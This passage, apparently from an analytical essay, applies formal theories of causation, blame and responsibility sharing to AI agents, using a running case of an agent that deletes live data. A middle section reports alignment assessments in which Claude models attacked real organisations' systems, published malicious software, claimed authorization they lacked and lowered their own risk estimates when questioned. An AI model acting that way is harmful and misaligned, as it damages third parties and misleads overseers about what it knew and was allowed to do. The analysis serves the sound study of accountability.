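| Assassin 2 turns switch 2 on | Detonator 3 sets off the bomb. His action is not a cause. | Detonator 2 sets off the bomb. His action is a cause. |
| Assassin 2 leaves switch 2 off | Detonators 1 and 3 set off the bomb. Leaving the switch off is a cause. | The bomb does not explode. |

By turning on his switch, Assassin 2 raised the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, but he had only a 0.4 chance of causing it. If he had left the switch off, he would have had a 0.6 chance of causing it, because detonator 1 works only when switch 2 is off. Under Braham and van Hees's condition, he did the best he could and so is not responsible for the explosion, even though he made it certain. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition, he is responsible, which is the right answer.

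The objection depends on how much detail the model contains. Braham and van Hees's own framework links people's choices directly to the outcome, so it would include only that either switch is enough. In that model, turning on switch 2 always causes the explosion and leaving it off never does, which makes Assassin 2 responsible. The objection arises when someone applies their condition to a model that includes the detonators. But an analysis of AI agents needs such models, because many steps usually lie between a command and a loss.

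In the firing squad case, ten trained marksmen execute a prisoner, and each is sure that the others will fire. None of them could have made the death less likely, so by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition alone, nobody is responsible. Beckers finds this unacceptable. Each marksman does meet Braham and van Hees's condition, because each could have avoided causing the death by holding fire.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would partly accept the verdict. They discuss a man who votes for a candidate whom the army would have installed anyway. They think it reasonable that the voter deserves no blame for the result if the army was certain to succeed, but they add that such things are never certain. A marksman who allowed for a small chance that the others would miss would then deserve a small amount of blame, which still seems far too little for deliberately shooting someone. In an example about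 overfishing, they also suggest that a group can be treated as a single agent. The squad would then be fully to blame, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to assign that blame to its members.

Beckers's combined condition gives the right answer in both examples. Its weakness is that the probability of causing the outcome matters only when the outcome is *exactly* as likely either way. Suppose the squad has a one-in-a-million chance of missing, and a captain who never misses will shoot the prisoner if any marksman refuses. Refusing now raises the chance of death from 0.999999 to 1. A marksman who fires has made the death as unlikely as he could, so under this condition he is not responsible, even if he fired only because he enjoys it. It is hard to believe that such a small difference in probability removes his responsibility.

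### Degrees of blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner quantify their comparison. For each available alternative, let δ be the amount by which the action raised the probability of the outcome compared with that alternative, or 0 if it did not raise it. If all actions are equally burdensome, the degree of blameworthiness is the largest δ.

| Party | Chance of loss after its action | Chance after its best alternative | Degree |
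|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, when it deletes the volume | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| User, when granting broad credentials | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Developer, when shipping without a check | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0045 |

The agent's figure assumes that it knew what the volume held.

Cost matters because people do not usually blame someone for refusing a very great sacrifice. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, doing nothing raised the chance of Tom's death from 0 to 1, yet few would blame Bob. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore multiply δ by a discount:

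degree = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

If the alternative costs no more than the action, there is no discount. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the smaller the discount. Suppose again that stopping to verify takes the agent an hour. With N at 2 hours, the agent's degree of blameworthiness falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With N at 1,000 hours, it falls to 0.4995. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the discount "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation.

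Even with N set to the size of the harm, which was 1,000 hours in the earlier calculations, the formula doesn't compare the burden of a precaution with the risk it removes. For example, if a check wasted 10 hours in every session and prevented an expected loss of 0.0045 × 1,000 = 4.5 hours, adding it would do more harm than good, yet the formula would reduce the developer's blame for omitting it by only 1%. A test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) makes the comparison directly. In its usual modern form, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden would have been less than the expected harm it would have prevented. The developer would have to add the check if it wasted less than 4.5 hours per session.

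Braham and van Hees use a cut-off instead of a discount, by ignoring alternatives that nobody could reasonably demand. A driver who hands a car to an armed carjacker is not responsible for injuries caused when the carjacker uses it in a bank robbery. This avoids the need to choose N, but somebody still has to decide which demands are reasonable.

Beckers's degree of responsibility adds a second term:

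degree = rise in the chance of the outcome + α × rise in the chance of causing it

The formula compares the party's action with the alternative that makes the outcome least likely, and α is the weight of the causal term. That term counts as 0 if it is negative, and the degree is 0 for a party that is not responsible. The deleting agent's degree is 0.5 + 0.5α, because its action raised both chances from 0 to 0.5. Assassin 2's degree in the bombing is 0.4, and a marksman's is α. The value of α therefore determines how much responsibility someone bears for causing a death that would have happened anyway, and Beckers doesn't propose one. If α is above 1, the deleting agent's degree is also above 1.

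Both measures make a party's blame depend on what it expected of others. Beckers imagines a reliable assassin and a hesitant one who almost never shoots. This time both shoot, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. The reliable assassin expected to be the only one shooting, so by his own estimate his shot raised the chance of death much more, and he is more responsible. If the killing had needed both bullets, the hesitant assassin would be more responsible, because he could expect his unusual decision to determine whether the victim died. Beckers cites experiments by Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado in which people's judgements followed both patterns. The deletion case resembles the two-bullet version. The user could be almost certain that the agent would not delete anything, whereas the agent already had the credentials when it acted.

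### One session or a hundred thousand

The developer's 0.0045 looks negligible beside the agent's 0.5. But the developer decided once for all its customers. Over 100,000 sessions, shipping without a check leads to an expected 500 losses instead of 50, a difference of 450. The other parties' choices look different on this scale too:

| Careless choice | Times in 100,000 sessions | Degree each time | Expected extra losses |
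|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes on a guess | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 |
| User grants broad credentials | 50,000 | 0.01 | 500 |
| Developer omits the check | 100,000 (one decision) | 0.0045 | 450 |

The hundredfold gap between the agent and the developer in a single session thus comes almost entirely from *when* they acted. A party that acts early leaves more room for things to go well afterwards, so each instance of its carelessness carries less risk, but there are more instances. (These totals overlap, since the same loss can appear in every row.)

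If one calculates a single degree of blame for the developer's whole policy, the result depends on how one describes the outcome. Suppose the sessions are independent and the outcome is "at least one customer loses data". The developer's degree of blame is then 0.0045 for one session and about 0.54 over 200 sessions. Over 100,000 sessions it is practically 0, because some customer would almost certainly lose data even with the check. For the same number of sessions, it is practically 1 if the outcome is "more than 100 customers lose data".

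Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner regard this dependence on the outcome as a strength. In one of their examples, six people are about to die, and pulling a lever would give one of them an 80% chance of survival but wouldn't help the other five. Someone who doesn't pull it is to blame to degree 0.8 for that one person's death and not at all for the other five. This works well when one can tell which deaths were unavoidable. The developer's customers aren't divided beforehand into those whose losses are avoidable and those whose losses aren't, so the expected number of extra losses better measures how bad its policy was.

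On that measure, a developer with 100,000 sessions is more to blame than one with 1,000 that made the same omission. This seems fair, because the larger developer could expect to do a hundred times as much harm, but designing a check would not cost it a hundred times as much. A customer who has lost data, however, wants to know whether a check would have prevented that particular loss. The relevant figure for that is the probability of necessity, 0.9.

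### Intention

None of these degrees depends on what a party was trying to achieve. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately, assuming that a party chooses whatever has the highest expected utility for it. Roughly, a party intends to affect something if it would have had no reason to act if that thing had been fixed to turn out the same way anyway. To intend a particular result, the party must also have thought it the best one possible. A surgeon whose patient dies in a risky cancer operation intended to affect whether the patient survived, but did not intend the death.

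In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's main example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would not bother with the bomb, so he intends Rufus's death. He would plant it even if it had no effect on Sibella, so he does not intend hers. This test fails if Louis wants both of them dead, because each death alone would be reason enough to plant the bomb. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for a smallest set of outcomes such that Louis would have no reason to act if all of them were going to happen anyway. He intends everything in that set.

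The deleting agent was trying to repair a fault. It would have had no reason to delete anything if the fault had been about to disappear by itself, but it would still have had its reason if the records had been about to vanish anyway. By this definition, it intended the repair and not the loss. This clearly improves on Broersen's definition of an attempt, by which all three parties were attempting to lose the data.

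Intention also depends on the choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, whoever diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, they intend his death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is right for someone who cannot imagine the collision without the death. The agent that mistook live data for test data could easily "imagine" removing the volume without losing any records, so separate variables suit it. They would be much less suitable for an agent that knew what the volume held.

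### Whose probabilities count

Nobody in the deletion case intended the loss, so any blame must be for carelessness. How careless the agent was depends on whose probability estimates one uses. The first two figures in the middle column are invented.

| Whose probabilities | Chance that the volume holds live data | Agent's degree of blame |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Those of a reasonable party in its place | 0.2 | 0.1 |
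| Those the best evidence supports | 1 | 0.5 |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition works with any of these probabilities, but they argue against always using the party's own. A driver who has had several beers may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely, and a doctor may sincerely believe that a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read its warnings. In both cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities the person should have had. If the party's own estimate always counted, a developer that never measured how often its agents delete things could keep its estimate, and so its blame, close to zero.

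Using the best evidence has the opposite fault, because it would mean blaming an anaesthetist who had every reason to trust a patient's chart that turned out to be wrong. Using a reasonable party's probabilities excuses the anaesthetist but not the doctor, which seems right. It requires a judgement about how much checking is reasonable, and that depends on how much effort checking takes. If one quick query would have shown what the volume held, a reasonable agent would have made it and learned that the data were live.

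The law draws a similar distinction between recklessness and negligence. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person is unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it. Both must also fall far short of the conduct expected of a reasonable or law-abiding person, whereas civil negligence requires only a lack of reasonable care. A developer that found the 2% deletion rate in testing and still shipped without a check might be reckless, while one that never ran such tests might be negligent.

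### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a party whose stated beliefs differed greatly from its evidence. The company examined four incidents in which its Claude models attacked real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models' instructions falsely described each exercise as a simulation without internet access and did not state which systems the models were allowed to attack.

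The models had good reason to believe their instructions at first, but such a reason weakens as contrary evidence accumulates. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that its surroundings are simulated, and then makes seven independent observations, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. It should now put the probability that the internet is real at about 56%.

Claude Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions in its exercise and published malicious software in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model mostly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic's researchers later showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies classified 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. The original model had clearly done so for about 1% of its actions. A fresh copy is a useful stand-in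 for the reasonable party because it has the same abilities but no half-finished task that might bias it. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the original model because the copies saw each result without the earlier context.

It is harder to tell what the model itself believed. In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had said. Researchers interrupted the Mythos 5 run at different points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had settled on its plan, up to about 88% of the answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the software, almost none did. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to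 1 or 2% when asked why it was going ahead. A party's own probability estimates are a poor basis for excusing it if it lowers them whenever they become inconvenient.

Other results point towards recklessness. The researchers reran the model from just before it committed to the plan, with added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only after an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live host on the public internet. If the model's comments about the target reflect any real awareness of risk, its behavior is close to what the law calls recklessness. Anthropic uses the word more broadly, for a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm, whether or not the model is aware of the risk.

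Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. When researchers asked whether the model had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had granted the authorization, it conceded every time that nobody had.

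The three epistemic conditions all concern the probability of an outcome, so they don't cover Opus 4.7's mistake, which was about permission. It knew that it was downloading real people's data but wrongly believed that it was allowed to. Such a belief can excuse someone who had good grounds for it, but Opus 4.7 gave up its belief at the first follow-up question, so the belief was not well founded. The belief did affect the model's actions. In reruns, a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate at which the model touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

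### Luck

An unreleased research model in the same investigation attacked several outside systems, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original run may have stopped by luck, so it is unclear whether the model deserves less blame for that run than for one that continued.

Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck, after two papers that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel presented in 1976. Nagel describes a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the child's death. If no child appears, he has been just as careless but has much less to reproach himself with. Most people believe that nobody deserves blame for what they could not control, yet they blame the driver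 far more if the child dies. Nagel thought the conflict was real and offered no solution.

In Williams's example, a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. He will still feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander would not, and we would think less of him if he shrugged it off. But agent-regret is not blame, so the example does not show that bad luck makes anyone more blameworthy.

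Michael Zimmerman replied in *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002) that luck affects how many things people are responsible for, but not how responsible they are. Only one of Nagel's two drivers is responsible for a death, but both deserve equal blame because they took the same risk. Broersen reached a similar conclusion about his drunk driver.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blame uses only probabilities from before the action, so the deleting agent's blame is 0.5 whether or not the backup works. Beckers's degree of responsibility is 0.5 + 0.5α if the data are lost and 0 if they survive, because there is then no loss to be responsible for. He still finds fault with a lucky party, writing that an assassin whose bullet arrives too late is not responsible for the death but that the act is blameworthy.

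Ordinary judgement seems to use both standards. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2008 study by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people judge how wrong an action was mainly by the person's state of mind, but also consider the outcome when they decide on punishment. This helps explain why people have conflicting reactions to Nagel's drivers, but it doesn't show that the unlucky driver deserves a harsher punishment. A bad outcome can be evidence that someone took a larger risk than they admit. When the risk is already known, as in the deletion case, the outcome gives no further reason for blame. Compensation still has to depend on the outcome, because only an actual loss needs repairing.

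Judging by risk is also more practical when the same choice applies to many runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a separate test in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The decision to allow internet access was the same in every run, so it was no better in the 34 where the model took no such actions.

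Luck also matters less as the number of runs grows. A user can grant broad credentials for years and never lose anything, but a developer that ships without a check has a 95% chance of seeing between about 455 and 545 losses in 100,000 independent sessions, so its record will closely match the risk it took.

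## How much responsibility, and whether shares must add up

Even if a customer has shown that the user, the agent and the developer were all careless and all caused a loss of data, an investigator must still decide how much of the loss each should answer for. The investigator can score each party separately by how much its own conduct mattered, or divide a fixed total among them. In the deletion case, separate scores add up to almost three times the loss, and people disagree about whether that is a problem.

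### How close an action was to being critical

Chockler and Halpern begin *Responsibility and Blame* with an election. Under the 2001 Halpern–Pearl definition, everyone who votes for Mr. B is a cause of his victory, whether he beats Mr. G by 11 votes to 0 or by 6 to 5. But each of these voters seems less responsible for the victory when the vote is 11 to 0.

An action is critical if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. Let k be the smallest number of other things one would have to change to make the action critical. Then

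degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

and an action that is not a cause has degree 0. In the 6–5 election every winning vote is already critical, so k is 0 and each of the six voters has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became critical, so each voter has degree 1/6.

In the deletion case, the broad credentials and the deletion are both but-for causes, so the user and the agent each score 1. The developer also scores 1 if a check would have caught the deletion. If a check would have missed it, one has to suppose a better check before its absence becomes critical, so k is 1 and the developer scores 1/2. Nobody can find out which is true, so an auditor can only work out the expected score:

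0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95

This treats the quality of the check as something one may change. An auditor who treats it as background would replace the 1/2 with 0 and get an expected value of 0.9, the probability of necessity.

Chockler and Halpern remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their "degree of responsibility". It would be less misleading, because the score ignores what a party knew, what it intended and what else it could have done.

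### Adding what the party believed

Chockler and Halpern's second measure, the degree of blame, accounts for what a party knew. It is the degree of responsibility the party should have expected its action to have, given the probabilities it assigned to different situations before acting.

In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1, and the other nine have 0. All ten have degree of blame 1/10, because each thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that his shot will kill. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has a blank could have responsibility 1 and blame 0.

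In the deletion case, we multiply the probability each party could have assigned to a loss when it acted by the responsibility it would expect to have for that loss.

| Party | Chance of a loss after its action | Expected responsibility if there is a loss | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, when it deletes the volume | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| User, when granting broad credentials | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
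| Developer, when shipping without a check | 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.00475 |

The figure for the agent again assumes that the agent knew what the volume held. The results match those for blameworthiness as a difference in probability, except that the developer's figure is 0.00475 instead of 0.0045. It is higher because the developer gets half a point for losses that a check would have missed.

One can also calculate expected responsibility after the outcome, when more is known. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Glenn catches a cold, which costs him $300. If the spray never prevents a cold, it causes one in three of the colds among people in Glenn's position. Joe's degree of blame is therefore 1/3, which suggests damages of $100. This is the same rule as payment in proportion to the probability of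 necessity.

### Totals above and below one

The three parties' expected degrees of responsibility in the deletion case add up to 2.95. Chockler and Halpern's definition puts no limit on the total. The six winning voters in the 6–5 election have a total of 6, while the eleven in the landslide have a total of about 1.8.

The total can also be less than 1. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy never misses, so one might rule out the possibility that he throws and misses. Suzy's throw then becomes critical only if one supposes that Billy didn't throw, so she scores 1/2. Billy scores 0 because his throw was not a cause, which makes the total 1/2.

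A fixed total also has the awkward consequence that one party's responsibility shrinks whenever someone else is found to be at fault too. The user could have saved the data by granting narrower credentials, and that remains true if the agent turns out to have been careless. American law often treats responsibility in a similar way. Chockler and Halpern cite the principle that a defendant's responsibility does not decrease because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Under joint and several liability, if Suzy and Billy break Ned's $100 bottle together and Billy has no money, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

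But Ned can only collect $100 once. If Suzy pays and then wants Billy to contribute, somebody has to decide his share, which separate scores don't determine. The scores also don't reflect how many other people were equally critical. The only voter in a 1–0 election has degree 1, and so does each of the 100 people who voted for the winner in a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern accept that a voter in the larger election might reasonably feel less responsible.

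Chockler and Halpern also consider two people who dump 900 and 100 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear only 999 pounds. The person who dumped 900 pounds seems more responsible for the collapse. Chockler and Halpern say that both have degree of responsibility 1/2 and propose weighting the variables to separate them. By their own definition, however, both have degree 1, because removing either load alone would have prevented the collapse. Weights don't change this, since they matter only when something else has to change before removing a load would prevent the collapse. If the porch had been able to bear only 50 pounds, either load would have been enough to collapse it, and the weighted scores would be 0.9 and 0.1.

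### More wrongful steps and a lower score

A party can lower the degree of responsibility of each of its actions by taking more harmful actions than the harm requires. Suppose an agent posts a password in one public channel and a thief uses it. The post has degree 1. If the agent had posted it in ten channels, any of which would have been enough for the thief, nine posts would have to be removed before the theft depended on the remaining one, so each post would have degree 1/10.

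The obvious remedy is to score the agent's conduct as a whole. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* does this by adapting Chockler and Halpern's measure. For each cause the agent took part in, the adapted measure divides the number of the agent's actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency. The agent's score is the highest of these fractions.

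This leaves another way to get a lower score, which is to plan wrongful steps that turn out to be unnecessary. In the example of the poisoned water, an assassin with no plan to try again has a score of 1. If the assassin does have such a plan, the contingency contains the second opportunity. That makes two actions in total, so the score falls to 1/2. (Chockler and Halpern's original formula would still give the first poisoning degree 1, because it counts only departures from what actually happened, and the assassin did leave the water alone the second time.)

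An AI agent programmed to retry a failed deletion up to 99 times would get a responsibility score of only 1/100 if the deletion succeeded on the first try. Triantafyllou and his co-authors prevent this by not counting the agent's own actions in the size of the contingency. The persistent assassin and the retrying agent then both score 1. But the correction excludes only the agent's own actions, so if ten copies of a model were each ready to send the same command, the copy that sent it would still score 1/10 unless the investigator treated all ten as one party.

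### Dividing a total with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides a total among the members of a group. Each member's share is the average change in the total when that member joins, taken over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time. The average is needed because the change can depend on who has already joined.

Applying this to harm requires a figure for every smaller group, which depends on what everyone outside the group is assumed to do. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) assumes that parties inside the group act as they actually did, while those outside do whatever makes the harm least likely.

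In an example of the method, two self-driving vehicles approach a snowy junction without braking. They will collide unless at least one stops. The first vehicle has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop if it brakes, and the second has a 0.6 chance.

| Vehicles that keep to what they did | What the other vehicles do | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| First only | the second brakes | 0.6 |
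| Second only | the first brakes | 0.2 |
| Both | – | 1 |

If the first vehicle joins first, it raises the chance of a collision from 0.12 to 0.6, an increase of 0.48. If it joins second, it raises the chance from 0.2 to 1, an increase of 0.8. Its share is the average of the two increases, 0.64. The second vehicle's increases are 0.08 and 0.4, so its share is 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88. Neither vehicle bears the remaining 0.12, because that much risk would have existed even if both had braked.

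The first vehicle has the larger share because it was better able to stop, so its failure to brake made more difference. That seems fair to a driver who has good brakes and doesn't use them. But by the same reasoning, a vehicle with no working brakes would bear no responsibility for failing to brake. To hold its owner responsible, the model would have to include the earlier decision to put it on the road.

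### Shares in the deletion case

In the deletion case, the figure is 0 for any group missing either the user or the agent, because the missing party would act carefully and prevent the loss. It is 0.05 for the user and the agent together, since the developer would include a check, and 0.5 for all three. This table shows what each party adds in each order.

| Order of joining | Developer | User | Agent |
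|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, user, agent | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Developer, agent, user | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| User, developer, agent | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent, developer, user | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| User, agent, developer | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Agent, user, developer | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.15** | **0.175** | **0.175** |

Splitting the 0.5 into two parts makes this easier to see. A check would have removed 0.45 of the risk, and all three parties share that, at 0.15 each. The user and the agent share the remaining 0.05, which gives them another 0.025 each.

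The shares add up to the chance of a loss. Once everyone knows that the backup failed, all the figures double, so the developer bears 30% of the loss and the user and the agent bear 35% each. The percentages are the same if the calculation starts before release, when the total risk is only 0.005, but the agent's degree of blame is about a hundred times the developer's.

The developer's share depends heavily on what else it could have done. If it could have kept the agent off the market, it could have removed the whole risk, and each party's share would be one third of the total. If the best check it could build would have caught only 40% of deletions, its share would fall from 0.15 to about 0.07, while the user's and the agent's would each rise to about 0.22. Its options should therefore include any better check it could have developed with more investment.

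The shares also depend on the number of parties. Suppose the company that hosted the data could have prevented the loss by keeping a second copy. Adding the host as a fourth party cuts the developer's share from 0.15 to about 0.11 and gives the other three about 0.13 each. Chockler and Halpern's scores for the original parties would not change. It makes sense for the agent's side to pay less if the host also has to contribute to the same bill, but the fact that the host kept only one copy does not make the agent's guess less careless.

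Mu and Najib prove that the shares in their measure always add up to the avoidable part of the risk. They also claim that a party's share cannot fall when an outcome is replaced with a broader one that includes it. The deletion case is a counterexample. The data is lost only if an agent with broad credentials issues a delete command, so the issuing of that command is the broader outcome. The developer's share of the loss is 0.15, but its share of the broader outcome is 0, because a check would not have stopped the agent from issuing the command. The error in the proof is to assume that larger figures for the groups mean larger shares, when shares depend on the differences between those figures. The result for the developer is sensible, so the counterexample does not show a flaw in the measure.

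### What a share leaves out

The next table compares Chockler and Halpern's degree with the Shapley value in simple cases. Each figure is for a single winning voter or assassin.

| Case | Degree of responsibility | Sum of degrees | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election won 1–0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Election won 100–99 | 1 | 100 | 1/100 |
| Election won 6–5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| Election won 11–0 | 1/6 | about 1.8 | 1/11 |
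| Two assassins, one bullet enough | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two assassins, both bullets needed | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value distinguishes the voter in the 1–0 election from one in the 100–99 election, while Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility does not. But the Shapley value gives each assassin 1/2 whether or not the other's bullet was needed. When both bullets are needed, either assassin could have saved the victim by not firing. The shares don't reflect this because they must add up to 1.

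Similar problems arise when a group is treated as a single agent. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) assigns blame to groups, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had suggested, then divides it among individuals using the Shapley value. In the firing squad whose ten members all have live bullets, each marksman gets 1/10 of the blame. That is better than no blame, but each member of a squad of a hundred would get only 1/100 for deliberately shooting someone.

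In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) study games in which players move in sequence and may not know what others have done. They ask which groups could have prevented an outcome, both from the start of the game and along the course it actually took. They separate what a group could knowingly have prevented from what it caused unknowingly, and use cooperative game theory to turn the answers into shares of responsibility.

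In the deletion case, a simple version of this idea would give a group a figure of 1 if it could have guaranteed that the data would survive and 0 if it could not. The user and the agent would then get 1/2 each, and the developer would get nothing because its check might have failed. If the developer could have withheld the agent, all three would get 1/3. This version has the same problem as stit logic, which ignores imperfect safeguards. Mu and Najib avoid the problem by using probabilities for the groups' figures.

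Baier and colleagues also object that Chockler and Halpern's degree does not account for how many causes a party took part in. The 2022 paper on actual causality addresses this with a family of scores that average over all causes. In the deletion case, if a check would have worked, each of the three parties' actions is a cause by itself, so each party scores 1/3. If a check would have failed, only the user's and the agent's actions are causes, and they score 1/2 each. The developer's expected score is therefore 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, and the user and the agent each have an expected score of 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.35. These scores equal the Shapley shares for a loss after the backup has failed, although the calculation is different and the paper does not require scores to add up to 1.

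Some scores in this family also count how many alternatives would have improved the outcome. In the five-round Goofspiel game, either agent could have won the game for the team by changing its opening bid, but one had two better bids and the other had three. Counting these bids shifted responsibility towards the agent with three. This works in a card game because the options are fixed, but a language-model agent can express the same safe action in many ways, so the count would depend mostly on how the investigator grouped them.

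### Five rules for assigning blame

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare the Shapley value with four other rules. They define the total as the gap between the parties' average performance and the best they could have achieved together. They then calculate how much each group could have improved the result by changing its own conduct while everyone else acted as before. In the deletion case, the developer alone could have reduced the risk by 0.45, and every other group by 0.5.

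The rules use these figures in different ways:

- *Marginal contribution* gives each party the improvement it could have made alone.
- The *Shapley value* averages the improvement a party adds over all orders of joining.
- The *Banzhaf index* averages the improvement a party adds over all groups it could join, giving each group equal weight.
- *Max-efficient rationality* hands out as much blame as possible without giving any group more than the improvement it could have made.
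- *Average participation*, which is new in the paper, splits each group's possible improvement equally among its members and then averages over all groups. It leaves out members who could not have added anything to any group.

| Rule | Developer | User | Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.45 |
| Shapley value | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.5 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.1125 | 0.1375 | 0.1375 | 0.3875 |
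| Max-efficient rationality | 0 to 0.45 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average participation | 0.160 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.493 |

The methods of Triantafyllou et al. and of Mu and Najib give the same Shapley shares. Mu and Najib start with careful parties and make them careless one at a time, whereas Triantafyllou et al. start with careless parties and make them careful. Each order in one calculation is the reverse of an order in the other, so the averages are equal.

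Max-efficient rationality does not give a single answer here. It would allow an investigator to put the entire 0.5 on the user, or on the agent, or to put 0.45 on the developer and 0.05 on either of the others. Choosing among these requires an extra rule, and in this case that rule would almost entirely determine the shares.

Triantafyllou and colleagues judge the rules by several properties, of which these five are the most important for comparing them:

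- *Efficiency*: the blame adds up to exactly the total.
- *Validity*: the blame never adds up to more than the total.
- *Symmetry*: two parties get equal blame if they would have improved every group by the same amount.
- *Rationality*: no group gets more blame than the improvement it could have made.
- *Performance monotonicity*: a party does not get more blame for switching to conduct with an equal or better result, if nobody else changes what they do.

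| Property | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | no | yes | no | no | weaker form |
| Validity | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Rationality | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Performance monotonicity | yes | no | no | no | weaker form |

A "no" means the rule violates the property in at least some cases. Average participation always distributes the average of the groups' possible improvements, which is usually less than the full total. It satisfies performance monotonicity if the switch does not change which parties could have added something to a group.

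An investigator should be willing to give up rationality, because it can leave no one to blame for a harm that agents could have prevented together. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot, neither could have saved the victim by holding fire alone, so a rule that satisfies rationality blames neither of them, even though the victim would have lived if both had held fire.

An experiment shows the same problem on a larger scale. Four simulated agents moved through a graph with an upper and a lower level, and always chose the upper one. They would have done better if enough of them had chosen the lower one. The researchers varied how many were needed.

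Only the Shapley value always assigned exactly the total blame. When one agent was enough to fix the problem, marginal contribution assigned more than the total, because each agent could have fixed it alone. When two were needed, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame, and the Banzhaf index assigned too much. Average participation never assigned too much, but it assigned much less as the number of agents needed rose.

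None of these rules depends on whether a party did what it was supposed to do. In another of the paper's examples, one driver ignores a stop sign and hits a second driver who is keeping to the speed limit. The first driver could not have avoided the accident by acting differently, but the second would probably have avoided it by speeding. If blame depends only on consequences, the law-abiding driver deserves more of it. Before using any of these rules to divide the loss in the deletion case, someone likewise has to decide which precautions each party was obliged to take.

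### More blame for a better result

Under the Shapley value, a party can receive more blame after improving the result. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove this with a small game that can be pictured as two agents looking after a broken system. If both do nothing, the result is worth 0. If one does nothing and the other makes a full repair, it is worth 2, the best possible result. If either applies a quick patch, the result is worth 0.9 and the other can no longer make the full repair.

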